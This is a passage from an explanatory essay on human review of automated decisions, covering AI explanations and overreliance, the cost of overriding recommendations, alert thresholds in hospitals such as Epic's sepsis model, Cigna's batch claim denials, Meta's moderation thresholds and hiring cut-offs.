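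The tags saved moderators 1.34 seconds a post, or 7.4% of the average time, while the rule text saved no time. Neither changed accuracy significantly, even on harmless posts that the simulated system had flagged or on posts with wrong explanations. The tags therefore made moderators faster but did not help them catch errors. Most of the tags came from human annotators, and the researchers made 80% of the explanations correct, a higher rate than the models then available could reach.

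### When a language model writes the reasons

Language models can now write a fluent explanation for every case. Marusich and colleagues showed 320 online participants short profiles with GPT-4o's prediction of whether a person earned above a certain income or a student would pass a course. Some participants saw only the prediction, while others also saw a paragraph explaining it in one of three styles. Those who saw explanations followed the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong, and their overall accuracy did not change significantly. The more persuasive explanations may also have made it harder to tell right predictions from wrong ones, but that finding comes from an exploratory analysis.

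Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, found a pattern close to the one in the invented recruiter's table. They had 240 people judge used-car prices with advice from an AI that combined photographs and technical specifications. Written explanations made participants more accurate, but also made them follow the AI more often whether or not it was right. The AI was usually right, so agreeing with it more often was enough to raise accuracy.

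Some participants also saw separate assessments based on the photographs and the specifications. People followed the AI more when the two assessments agreed, although the researchers had set its accuracy at 75% whether or not they agreed. Disagreement between the assessments did not change people's decisions. A screen that shows "CV: good fit" and "interview: good fit" side by side could also lead recruiters to follow the AI more, particularly if one model produced both.

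The strongest evidence in favour of written reasoning comes from radiology. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each. Some worked without AI. The others saw GPT-4's diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were the most accurate, 12.2 percentage points ahead of those without AI and 7.2 points ahead of those who saw only a diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists identify and correct the model's errors.

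Their figures for wrong diagnoses only partly support this. Radiologists followed 30% of the wrong diagnoses that came with reasoning and 25% to 31% of those that came with little or none. With the list, they followed a wrong first choice 63% to 80% of the time. GPT-4 was also right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step, against 75% when it gave a plain diagnosis, so the radiologists who saw its reasoning had better advice to follow. In cases where all three formats were equally right or wrong, the reasoning no longer made a significant difference. The researchers point out that this comparison leaves out cases where the AI's help mattered most, and another analysis that adjusted for correctness still favoured the reasoning. But the model was wrong in only four of the 20 cases when it gave its reasoning, too few to settle how well radiologists catch errors. The model alone was more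 accurate than any of the groups.

*Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) proposes that language models settle easy moderation cases quickly and write reasons for human experts on the hard ones, where culture or intent is unclear. A moderator is least sure of her own view in these hard cases and so, by Barot's account, most open to influence. Calabrese and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which wrong explanations persuaded crowdworkers to change their minds about whether a post was hateful. *ComplLLM* (2026) instead provides a short excerpt from the conversation and one sentence naming a pattern, such as promoting violence, that matters given the judgements already made. A moderator can check an excerpt against the conversation more easily than she can test a whole argument.

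Evidence from hiring is thinner. *Explained, yet misunderstood* (2025) studied HR managers using a recruiting recommender with explanations. Managers with higher AI literacy scored lower on an objective measure of how well they understood the screens, possibly because people overestimate their own literacy. The study concerns managers' understanding of the explanations, not how many bad recommendations they rejected.

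### When checking is cheaper than doing the work

The best-supported account of these mixed results is that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefit. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) describes a person as choosing between doing the task alone, checking the AI's answer, and accepting it, which takes the least effort. An explanation makes checking more attractive if it makes checking much easier than doing the task unaided and if the person gains something from being right. If following the explanation takes as much work as the task itself, many people will skip it.

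In five studies, 731 online participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. As an explanation, some participants also saw the AI's route highlighted, which passed through a wall when the AI was wrong. The highlighting made people less likely to accept wrong answers in large mazes, where finding the way alone was slow, but not in small ones. Written directions ("left, up, right, up") did not help, since they took so much effort to follow. When the researchers used blue for the part of the route after it crossed a wall, none of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong answer. Participants also accepted fewer wrong answers when a correct one earned them 50 cents instead of one cent.

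This account fits several of the other experiments. A Snapchat moderator can check a tag on two words at a glance, but if she is shown the general text of a rule, she has to find the offending words herself. After reading a paragraph about why a student will probably pass, the reader still faces nearly the same prediction problem. A recruiter could check "no customs paperwork found" in seconds by searching the CV, unless the applicant had described the work in other words, but would have to read the whole CV to check "limited overall fit".

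The mazes also made errors unusually easy to recognise, because anyone can see when a route goes through a wall. A recruiter can't check a recommendation this way, because nobody can know yet whether an applicant would do the job well. She can check the facts in an explanation but not the prediction drawn from them. Even if the facts are true, the software may not have relied on them. She might confirm that an applicant has had three short jobs and accept a low score that actually depended on his postcode. Highlights can also draw her attention away from anything the software overlooked.

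The clinicians' heatmaps challenge the account more directly. Jabbour told The Hospitalist, a medical news outlet, that her team had considered the biased model's heatmaps obvious because they focused entirely on areas unrelated to the illness. A glance should have been enough, yet the clinicians still followed the model. The account could still hold, because the clinicians may not have known how to read a heatmap, which would have made checking take more effort than it seemed to. But if researchers estimate that effort only after seeing the result, the account can explain any result. Vasconcelos and colleagues did measure how much people valued different explanations in their fifth study, and the value was higher for easy explanations and for hard mazes. Their account also wrongly predicted that highlighting would reduce overreliance in medium-sized mazes, where it had no clear effect.

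Reviewers at work may also have less reason to check explanations than study participants who can earn a bonus. A recruiter who spent 20 seconds checking each explanation would need an hour and forty minutes to check 300 applications. If her employer measures her by how quickly she clears the list, she has little reason to spend that time, and if she does find an error, she may have to write a justification for rejecting the recommendation.

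## What it costs a reviewer to disagree

On many review screens, agreeing with the software takes one click and disagreeing takes several steps. A recruiter who accepts "not recommended" presses a button and sees the next application. If she disagrees, she has to choose a reason from a menu, explain it in a text box and perhaps ask a manager to sign off.

Few companies set out to make disagreeing harder than agreeing. Matthaios Mantzios, a design consultant who helps draft European standards for the EU's AI Act, described how it happens in November 2026 on the Greek business site ot.gr. In his account, the product team wants fewer steps, the operations team wants speed, and the compliance team wants a record of every rejection. Each demand is reasonable, but together they mean that agreeing takes almost no effort while disagreeing requires paperwork. Mantzios draws on his experience of designing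 such screens and gives no measurements.

### Sixty cases an hour

Suppose a reviewer has to clear 60 cases an hour on a screen with these invented but plausible timings:

| Step | Agree | Disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Click the decision | 2 seconds | 2 seconds |
| Choose a reason from the menu | – | 5 seconds |
| Type two sentences | – | 45 seconds |
| Send the case to a supervisor | – | 10 seconds |
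| Total | 2 seconds | 62 seconds |

If she agrees with everything, the clicks take two minutes in total, which leaves her 58 seconds to read each case. Each disagreement takes another minute, or one second from every case in the queue, so with 12 disagreements she has 46 seconds per case. If she still reads each case for 58 seconds, she finishes 12 minutes late. A colleague who approves everything unread finishes in two minutes.

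Even a small extra step can make reviewers less likely to disagree with an AI. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 online participants checked figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from companies' tables of greenhouse gas emissions. Half of them had to enter the right figure whenever they marked one as wrong. These participants marked fewer figures as wrong than the others did and missed more of the real errors. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites the result in its discussion of automation bias.

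But the extra step also stopped people from changing figures that were already right. Overall accuracy was 68% with the extra step and 66% without it, and the difference disappeared when the researchers adjusted for participants' characteristics. Perhaps some people looked for a better figure, failed to find one and dropped their objection. A bonus for the most accurate 10% had no consistent effect, and Beck and colleagues suggest that it may have been too small or seemed out of reach. In the maze experiments, by contrast, participants made fewer errors when each correct answer earned them more.

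### What reviewers write in the reason field

A reason field lets the employer look up who departed from a recommendation, and why, if someone complains about the decision. It can also show the developer that the software keeps missing customs experience listed under another job title, and it gives an applicant who appeals something specific to dispute. But if the employer requires reasons only for overrides, it has no recorded reasons for rejecting applicants when the recruiter agreed with the software, and those applicants may be most of the people who appeal.

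Hospitals offer the most evidence on what people write when they disagree with a system, because prescribing software often asks doctors why they are ignoring a warning. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* describes a hospital that followed up the reasons doctors gave for overriding its most severe alerts. Of these overrides, 3,959 involved two drugs that can both disturb the heart's rhythm. The hospital sent the doctor a recommendation in 146 of those cases, because the patient's heart tracing already showed the effect or there was no suitable tracing on file. Doctors accepted about three quarters of the recommendations.

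Many of the reasons recorded for overriding an alert are useless to a reader. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* (Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues, 2022) examined 4.2 million overrides at two hospitals in Riyadh. Doctors chose "no overridden reason selected" for 38% of them and "physician approved override" for another 43%, which only restates that a doctor overrode the alert. They typed something in fewer than 0.5% of cases, and 68% of those entries were nonsense such as "CCCC" or "Gjgfh".

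Reviewers can also avoid giving a specific reason by choosing "other". In a study of drug alerts in primary care, *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, clinicians chose it for 98 of 496 overrides and explained themselves in only 18. Their most common choice was "will monitor as recommended", at 44%. This was also the most common reason, at 33%, in *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*. It records what a doctor intends to do, but the hospital doesn't know whether she did it unless someone checks later.

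The wording of a menu can also hide disagreement. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* covers an alert about blood pressure treatment for patients with kidney disease, which doctors overrode 742 times. In 88% of these overrides, they chose an option saying they would repeat the measurement, review the chart or talk to the patient. None of those options means that the alert was wrong. But in the 98 comments users typed, some objected to the recommendation, and others explained that the patient couldn't tolerate the drug or that another doctor should decide. Such comments can help the people who maintain the alerts, and *Why do users override alerts?* explores using a language model to summarise the comments.

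These studies are better evidence about the quality of reasons than about how often a recruiter will disagree with a score. A drug alert interrupts a doctor who has already decided what to prescribe. Disagreeing with the alert is often easier than accepting it, because she can finish the order as planned instead of changing it.

### What an override rate can mean

The override rate is easy to calculate from a log but hard to interpret, because a high rate doesn't necessarily mean that reviewers were careless. Doctors in Riyadh overrode 95% of alerts, and pharmacists who examined 307 of those overrides judged 79% of them appropriate. Four fifths of the alerts warned of duplicate drugs, and a doctor could set off several of these by combining tablets of different strengths to make up a nine-milligram dose of warfarin.

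The same 95% also included dangerous decisions. For the two types of alert about drug allergies, the pharmacists approved of only 39 of the 74 overrides they examined. Their 79% is not an estimate for the hospitals as a whole, because they looked at similar numbers of most types of alert regardless of how common each was. In the primary care study, reviewers judged 158 of the 496 overrides inappropriate, many because the drug combination risked a sharp fall in blood pressure or a dangerous reaction called serotonin syndrome.

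A high dismissal rate may also come from a fault in the alert. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes a reminder to check the medicines that newly admitted patients take at home. The reminder also appeared to outpatient clinicians who opened the record, and they had good reason to dismiss it.

A low override rate is just as ambiguous. With the same shares as in the accuracy formula (*p* of recommendations right, *a* of those accepted, *c* of the wrong ones rejected), a reviewer's override rate is *p*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *p*)*c*. If 90 out of 100 recommendations are right, a reviewer who rejects all ten wrong ones has an override rate of 10%, and so does a reviewer who accepts all ten wrong ones and rejects ten of the right ones. An employer that lengthens its override form may see the rate fall and conclude that the software has improved.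 To tell whether the software improved or the longer form deterred reviewers, the employer needs cases whose right answer it already knows.

### Making agreement slower

Designers can also make reviewers do extra work before they agree with an automated decision. Psychologists call such a step a cognitive forcing function. It interrupts a quick judgement at the moment of decision so that the person has to think. Clinicians have long used checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" for this purpose.

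*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three such designs with 199 online participants, who looked at photographs of meals and tried to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI correctly identified that ingredient 75% of the time. One design asked participants for their own answer before showing the AI's, another made them wait 30 seconds for the AI's suggestion, and the third showed the suggestion only if they clicked a button. Other participants saw the suggestion and its explanation immediately, or had no AI.

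| Share who identified the right ingredient | No AI | Immediate suggestion | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| All cases | 42% | 56% | 57% |

The forcing designs reduced the share who followed a wrong suggestion from 64% to 48%. Participants still did worse on those cases than people without AI, and their accuracy across all cases barely changed, presumably because they also rejected some correct suggestions. This trade-off is worthwhile if following wrong recommendations does more harm than overriding correct ones, as it might in triage, where acting on a mistakenly low urgency rating can be fatal.

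Participants found these designs more complex, and they gave the worst ratings to the ones that reduced overreliance most. People who enjoy demanding mental work benefited more on average. The added time depends on the design. In a queue of 60 cases an hour, a 30-second wait on each case would take up half the hour. Buçinca and colleagues found no significant difference between the three designs, so a button that reveals the advice might do about as well without the wait. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), a later study of AI-assisted writing, warns that too much disruption can make people perform worse.

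If a recruiter recorded her judgement before seeing the software's score, the score would not anchor her, and there would be a record of whether she later changed her mind. But she would have to assess every application herself, and the company may have bought the software to save that work.

People can also cling to their own first answer. Holmberg, Riveiro and Ziemke (2025), in *How do Levels of Automation in AI-Assisted Decision-Making Influence Cognitive Engagement?*, point out that a reviewer who commits early interprets the software's output in light of that commitment. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants whose first answer differed from the AI's switched to the AI's answer 82% of the time when they were least confident in their own, and 36% when they were most confident. This pattern is sensible if confident people are usually right.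 The figures are only a rough guide because they come from an exploratory analysis of 27 participants.

Prompts to reflect are a milder alternative. *First Impressions* (2026) cites an experiment by Li and colleagues in which an explanation combined with guided reflection made people more accurate at predicting diabetes and less reliant on wrong advice.

Employers could also ask reviewers to justify agreeing with the system as well as disagreeing. In *Think Before You Accept*, Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026) had 129 students at an American university write a proposal and then decide on eight AI suggestions for improving it. Four of the suggestions contained deliberate flaws, such as an invented theory with fictitious references. About half the students had to justify every decision to accept or reject a suggestion. They accepted 41% of the flawed suggestions, while the other students accepted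 65%, and they were no less likely to accept sound ones.

Many of the justifications were as empty as those in the hospital logs. Students wrote "worth adding" or "it's reasonable", and some repeated "Not really necessary" for every flawed suggestion. Having to write something may have helped mainly by slowing them down, although the experiment can't show why it worked. It also took place in a single class, so the effect might fade for a reviewer who fills in the same box every day.

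Excluding students who accepted everything, the typical student spent 297 seconds on the eight decisions with justifications and 121 seconds without, a difference of 22 seconds per decision. At that rate, requiring justifications would add 22 minutes to a queue of 60 cases. An employer could instead ask for reasons on a random tenth of decisions, which would add about two minutes, but Tao and colleagues did not test whether that would be enough.

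Where the extra work falls may also affect reviewers' morale. In Faas and colleagues' workshops, participants had 20 minutes to check an AI's grades for 82 test answers. Many checked the grades one by one, which they found frustrating and ineffective. They felt better about concentrating on borderline cases and the kinds of answer the AI tended to misjudge.

### Denying claims in batches

Bulk approval creates the greatest difference in effort between agreeing and disagreeing, because one click accepts many recommendations. Many American states require a doctor to review a claim before a health insurer rejects it on medical grounds. According to a 2023 investigation by ProPublica and The Capitol Forum, the insurer Cigna used a system called PxDx to compare claims with a list of the tests and treatments it accepted for each diagnosis. Company doctors then signed the resulting denials in batches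 without opening the patients' files. "We literally click and submit," a former Cigna doctor said, adding that 50 claims took ten seconds.

Internal documents showed that Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. The reviews took about 100 hours in total, and would have taken 5,000 at a minute per claim. Every month the company sent its doctors a scorecard showing how fast they had cleared these cases.

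Making denials cheaper also increased their number. An ordinary denial could cost a few hundred dollars to process, so Cigna had often found it cheaper to pay small claims. In 2014 it added a nerve test to the list after estimating that doing so would lead it to deny more than 17,800 claims a year that it had previously paid, saving about $2.4 million.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors could reject claims without examining them. The company told InsuranceNewsNet, a trade publication, that PxDx speeds up payment for common, relatively cheap services, and that most patients pay nothing extra when it denies a claim. It also said that the review happens after treatment, so nobody is refused care, and that the process is "not powered by AI or an algorithm" (Hilton, 2025, *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*).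 Cigna told Hilton that only a small subset of services goes through PxDx (*Plaintiff drops out of lawsuit accusing Cigna of improperly rejecting claims*). The EDPS's definition of automated decision-making includes rules written by people, so it would cover a system like this whether or not it uses AI.

Patients sued Cigna in a California federal court in July 2023. Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead* (2025) reports that Judge Dale Drozd dismissed their claims for denied benefits at the end of March 2025 but let them amend those claims. Drozd also found that three plaintiffs had no standing to challenge PxDx, because Cigna had produced evidence that their insurance claims never went through it.

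Judge Drozd allowed the plaintiffs to pursue a claim that Cigna had breached its duties to members of its health plans. The plan required a medical director to decide whether treatment was medically necessary. Cigna argued that its doctors met this requirement because they controlled the PxDx algorithm. Drozd rejected that reading, which would let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". The ruling did not determine what Cigna's doctors had actually done.

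The case is still open. On 30 October 2026 the plaintiffs asked to represent a class of 3 million people (Hoff, 2026, *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit*). In August the two sides had proposed a timetable for arguing over that request until March 2027 (*Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines*, 2026). The court had earlier scheduled the trial for 30 November 2027. A similar class action is under way in Connecticut.

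Removing the batch button might not, by itself, do much to stop reviewers from accepting every suggestion. In Tao and colleagues' experiment, 32% of students accepted all eight suggestions when they could do so with one option, and 31% did when they had to decide on each separately. The figure fell to 16% among those who had to write justifications. Each group had only about 65 students, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

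### When people adjust good advice

Making disagreement easier can also lower accuracy, as in an experiment that Sele and Chugunova summarise in *Putting a Human in the Loop* on the Oxford Business Law Blog. In 2021 they asked 292 students at ETH Zurich, a technical university, to predict other people's results in a maths test from short profiles. The students could take advice from a statistical model or from other people. The two sources gave almost identical estimates, and the students knew they were equally accurate on average.

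When students had to accept the estimate unchanged, they chose the model 66% of the time. Letting them adjust it raised that figure by seven percentage points and made them more confident in their predictions. Their adjustments made the final estimates less accurate, though the loss was not statistically significant when the advice came from the model. Students were also less likely to adjust estimates with large errors than those with small ones, and they tended to make smaller changes when they did adjust the worst estimates.

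The students had only a short profile and no special knowledge of the people in it. Allegheny hotline staff, who did recognise many scores that were too low, had heard the call and could open the family's records. A recruiter who can adjust a score with a slider, but has only the CV the software has already processed, is in much the same position as the students. She may do more good by phoning the applicant about his customs experience.

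## How thresholds decide which cases a person ever sees

A reviewer can disagree with an automated decision only if she sees the case. Suppose a hiring system rejects applicants who score below 65. An applicant who scores 61 will be sent a rejection unless the recruiter looks for his application, however easy it is to override the software. Whoever set the cut-off decided how much oversight his application would get, probably before he applied.

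### Four ways to divide the cases

The simplest arrangement is a single cut-off score. In hiring, people usually read the applications that score above it, and the software decides the rest. On a platform, the software may remove every post that scores above it and leave the others up.

With two cut-offs, the software decides the cases at both ends of the scale and people review those in between. A platform might automatically remove posts that score above 95, leave up those below 40 and send the rest to moderators. Meta has begun to use language models at the lower end. According to its *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), the models take posts out of the review queue when they classify them with high confidence as breaking no rule, which leaves moderators more time for posts that probably do.

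A deployer can also have people check a random sample of automatic decisions. Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains how the company estimates its error rate this way. Reviewers label samples of the posts Meta has acted on, and when two reviewers disagree, a third decides.

Developers can also train a model to choose which cases to hand over to people, a method called learning to defer. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026) traces it to a 2018 paper by Madras and colleagues, who wanted to make the combined decisions of people and software more accurate and fairer. *Too Much of the Same* (Pesenti, Teso and colleagues, 2026) describes several versions. Some compare the model's confidence with a threshold, while others use a second model to decide who should take each case. One version also estimates how likely a person is to get the case wrong, so that the software hands over the cases where a person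 has the greatest advantage over it. The developer still chooses what share of cases the software keeps, and people see only the rest.

### What a cut-off costs in hours

Three measures describe what a cut-off does. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the software flags, such as patients with sepsis who trigger an alert. Specificity is the share of all other cases that it does not flag. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged cases that are true. Computer scientists call sensitivity "recall" and positive predictive value "precision".

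Suppose a system scores 10,000 cases, of which 200 are true, and a reviewer needs six minutes for each flagged case. The deployer is choosing between two cut-offs.

| | Lower cut-off | Higher cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80% | 50% |
| Specificity | 90% | 98% |
| True cases flagged | 160 | 100 |
| Other cases flagged | 980 | 196 |
| All cases flagged | 1,140 | 296 |
| Positive predictive value | 14% | 34% |
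| True cases missed | 40 | 100 |
| Review time | 114 hours | about 30 hours |

Even at a specificity of 90%, the model wrongly flags 980 of the 9,800 other cases, six times the number of true cases it flags. If *q* is the share of all cases that are true, *s* the sensitivity and *t* the specificity, the positive predictive value is *qs* / (*qs* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *t*)). With 2,000 true cases instead of 200, the lower cut-off would give a positive predictive value of 67% instead of 14%, although the model would be no better at telling cases apart. A vendor's figure for positive predictive value therefore means little to a customer with a different share of true cases.

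The higher cut-off flags 296 cases, and the lower one adds 844, of which 60 are true. Reviewers find a true case every 18 minutes among the first 296 and every 84 minutes among the added 844. If the deployer used both cut-offs and had people review only the cases between them, reviewers would see only the 844 cases, where true ones are rare. The software would act alone on the top 296 and be wrong in 196 of them. Automatic action would need a much higher upper cut-off, and for some models no cut-off may be high enough.

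If 10,000 cases arrive every week, a department with one reviewer who has 30 hours a week for reviews can't use the lower cut-off. Its budget then determines the threshold, and therefore how many true cases nobody will see.

*The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026) shows how a threshold affects which posts moderators see on a large platform. Trained native speakers labelled 540,000 tweets posted on one day in September 2022, and about 0.29% were hateful. The best available models ranked about half of the hateful tweets in the top 3.2% of scores. In a batch of 10,000 tweets, 29 of them hateful, moderators would have to read about 320 tweets to find roughly 15 of the hateful ones.

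The researchers then simulated moderators working down a list of tweets ranked by predicted hatefulness and early engagement. As many moderators as Twitter had reported employing would have prevented only 24.5% of users' exposure to hateful tweets, averaged across six languages. Preventing a large share of the exposure took roughly 1,000 moderators in German and at least ten times as many in Arabic. Preventing 80% of the exposure in English would have cost about 1.3% of the company's annual revenue. Tonneau and colleagues assumed a slower review process than platforms probably use, so the real cost may be lower. They also used engagement as a stand-in for exposure, because they couldn't see how many people had viewed each tweet.

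### Epic's sepsis alert

Hospitals face the same trade-off with alerts for sepsis. Epic Systems, an American company that sells electronic health records, released a sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Wong, Otles and colleagues, who worked outside the company, tested the model and published the results in 2021 as *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*. At standard alert thresholds, the model missed two thirds of sepsis cases in admitted patients (a sensitivity of 33%), and seven out of eight alerts were false (a positive predictive value of 12%).

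One possible reason is that the model used antibiotic orders as a predictor. A doctor who orders antibiotics often already suspects an infection, so an alert based on her order may give her no new information.

In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis model, which each hospital can adjust with its own past cases. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 healthcare organisations still used the original. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the second version on 227,091 patient visits at four American health systems. For comparison, they found the threshold score that would catch 60% of sepsis cases at each health system.

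| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score needed as cut-off | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who developed sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Alerts per case caught within 12 hours | 35 | 26 | 22 | 21 |
| Sepsis cases excluded for lack of a usable score | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

The second version did better than the first at all four. At the same sensitivity, the first version's positive predictive value was 7% to 14%. But the cut-offs varied so much that a hospital could not safely copy another's. At Michigan, Emory's cut-off of 37 would have caught fewer than 60% of cases.

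A cut-off cannot flag a patient who has no score. Epic recommends discarding scores from a patient's first hour if there is no blood count yet, because those scores are unreliable. Wong and colleagues therefore excluded patients who met the criteria for sepsis within that hour. Including them would lower Michigan's figure for sepsis cases the alert caught in advance from 60% to about 42%. Staff could still have recognised the other cases without the alert.

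The number of alerts also depends on how a hospital counts them. Epic's model recalculates each patient's score every 15 minutes, so one patient can set off many alerts. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, 14.5% of the patients flagged at a cut-off of 25 developed sepsis. When the researchers counted every prediction separately, only about 4% of those above the cut-off were correct. Wong and colleagues found that silencing repeat alerts for eight hours would greatly reduce the number of alerts, though most of the remaining ones would still be false.

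Catching the last few patients brings many extra false alarms. *Prospective evaluation of an automated method to identify patients with severe sepsis* describes an older alert that caught 76.4% of cases with about 9.6 false alarms a day. A lower threshold would have caught 80.1%, with about 12 false alarms a day. On those figures, each extra patient caught would have meant roughly 80 more false alarms.

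Alert fatigue is the tendency of staff to pay less attention to alerts when they get too many, especially false ones. The two evaluations of Epic's second version counted alerts without measuring whether staff became less responsive. They therefore show that the conditions for fatigue exist, but not how much harm it does. As with the overrides in Riyadh, a high dismissal rate would not show the extent of the harm either.

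Research on visual search offers more direct evidence that rare targets are easier to miss. Pesenti and colleagues summarise experiments in which people missed more targets, and decided sooner that there was nothing to find, when no more than 10% of the images contained a target. The effect also appeared among trained staff in simulated airport screening and in real breast cancer screening. If it extends to sepsis alerts, a nurse could miss true ones because they are rare, even if she isn't tired. But judging an alert differs from searching an image, and none of these studies tested alerts.

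Wong and colleagues also did not examine whether the alert saved lives. A cut-off that sends staff to the right patients does little good if the staff would have treated those patients just as quickly without it.

### Meta asks for more confidence before removing posts

In December 2024 Meta was removing millions of posts a day. In January 2025 it announced that it would make fewer moderation mistakes by acting on fewer posts. It would still look for illegal content and severe violations automatically, but would rely more on users' reports for lesser violations. It also raised the confidence its systems needed before removing a post, and sometimes required several layers of review.

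Its later figures all point to fewer mistakes, though they don't all measure the same thing:

| Period | Meta's figure for mistakes |
|---|---|
| December 2024 | 10% to 20% of removals may have been wrong |
| Early 2025 | Mistakes in the United States down by half since late 2024 |
| Mid-2025 | Mistakes in the United States down by more than 75% |
| Third quarter of 2025 | Fewer than 10% of removals wrong on Facebook and fewer than 13% on Instagram |
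| End of the first half of 2026 | About 9% of removals wrong on Facebook and 8% on Instagram |

The mid-2025 figure comes from Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025). The worldwide figures come from Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) and *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026). Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* points out that Meta did not explain how it calculated the early halving.

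The number of mistakes can fall while the error rate stays the same. According to Ynet's *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold* (2026), Meta's reports show automatic removals fell from 35 million in the six months before the change to 17.2 million in the six months after. If 15% of removals were wrong in both periods, mistakes would still have fallen by about half, from about 5.3 million to 2.6 million. The worldwide error rates are better evidence of an improvement, but Meta has not confirmed that it measured them the same way as the December 2024 estimate.

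Precision also doesn't measure how many posts Meta should have removed but didn't. To track those, Meta estimates prevalence, the share of what users view that breaks its rules. In early 2025 the prevalence of bullying and harassment on Facebook rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.07–0.08%, which Meta attributed to a spike in such posts in March. The prevalence of violent and graphic content rose from 0.06–0.07% to about 0.09%, which Meta attributed partly to its work on reducing mistakes. It reported another rise in violent and graphic content in the second quarter and attributed it to the same work. Meta found little change for most other kinds of content. Comparisons over longer periods are unreliable because Meta later changed how reviewers label its samples.

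Critics found larger increases. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, used language models to classify nearly 8 million Facebook comments directed at 100 members of the US House of Representatives. It counted 7,600 violent threats in the six months after the change, up from 1,800 in the six months before. Security Management's *Violent Threats on Facebook Quadruple Against U.S. Congressmen* reports that abusive comments of all kinds rose from 24,000 to 78,000.

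Much of that increase came from the total number of comments rising from 2.2 million to 5.6 million. The rate of abuse also rose. Threats went from about 8 to 14 per 10,000 comments, an increase of roughly two thirds, and abusive comments of all kinds went from about 109 to 139 per 10,000. The higher thresholds were not the only change, because Meta had also begun to recommend more political content. The results are also less certain because the language models were right only about 79% of the time when people checked them. Meta questioned the conclusions and said its own data showed that the prevalence of hate speech was stable throughout 2025. Both findings could be right, because a platform-wide average can hide a sharp rise in abuse of a few politicians.

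Relying on users' reports also requires enough reviewers to read them. The Anti-Defamation League, which campaigns against antisemitism, reported 253 accounts and posts to Instagram that it considered hateful or extremist. Instagram removed 19, according to Fox Business' *ADL warns Meta policy shift could hurt ad revenue* (2026). In 20 cases, it replied that it did not have the capacity to review the report. Some of the other content may have stayed up because it was within Meta's rules.

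In *Wide-Ranging Decisions Protect Speech and Address Harms*, the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, criticised the company for hastily announcing changes that included less automatic detection. The Board asked Meta to assess whether less detection would do more harm in some countries, especially those in crisis, than in others.

Raising a threshold reduces one kind of error but increases another, while a better model can reduce both. Meta, which began introducing more advanced AI moderation in March 2026, says that in tests the new systems make 13% fewer mistakes than people and catch 10% more violations. Employees quoted in *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026) say that the tools struggle with nuance, especially outside English, and that layoffs have cut some moderation teams by half or two thirds. If the tools wrongly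 remove posts in other languages, fewer moderators are left to notice.

### The applicants nobody reads

In hiring, people usually review only the applicants who pass automated screening. Employers tend to use scoring tools before any direct contact with candidates, according to *Key findings*, a report by the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator. One company in the report receives around 10,000 applications for 100 apprentice and graduate jobs. The regulator found that the tension between efficiency and meaningful human involvement was most noticeable when employers rejected people.

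A recruiter will find many of the software's mistakes among the applicants who pass. If an unqualified applicant scores 80, she will probably notice when she reads the CV, or at the latest in the interview. The CV of a good applicant who scores 40, however, stays behind a link. After a few months the company can estimate the software's positive predictive value from the interviews, but it can't calculate sensitivity because it doesn't know how many good applicants the software missed.

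Complaints from managers who interview weak candidates can push the cut-off upwards. Raising it from 65 to 70 might reduce the complaints, but it would also reject more good applicants, few of whom would know that a threshold was the reason. An appeal can bring an unread application back into consideration, but only if the applicant requests it.

The company would learn more from a random sample. Suppose the recruiter reads 100 of the 1,700 applications that scored below 65, chosen at random, and finds four people worth interviewing. The company could then estimate that it was rejecting about 68 such people. Because the sample is small, the true number could be anywhere from about 20 to 170, but even 20 might be reason to reconsider the cut-off.

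Sampling is less informative when true cases are rare. In the worked example, the lower cut-off leaves 8,860 cases unflagged, and 40 of them are true. A random sample of 100 unflagged cases would include none of those 40 nearly two-thirds of the time, so a hospital that relied on one might wrongly conclude that its alert missed nobody.

### When the model is confident and wrong

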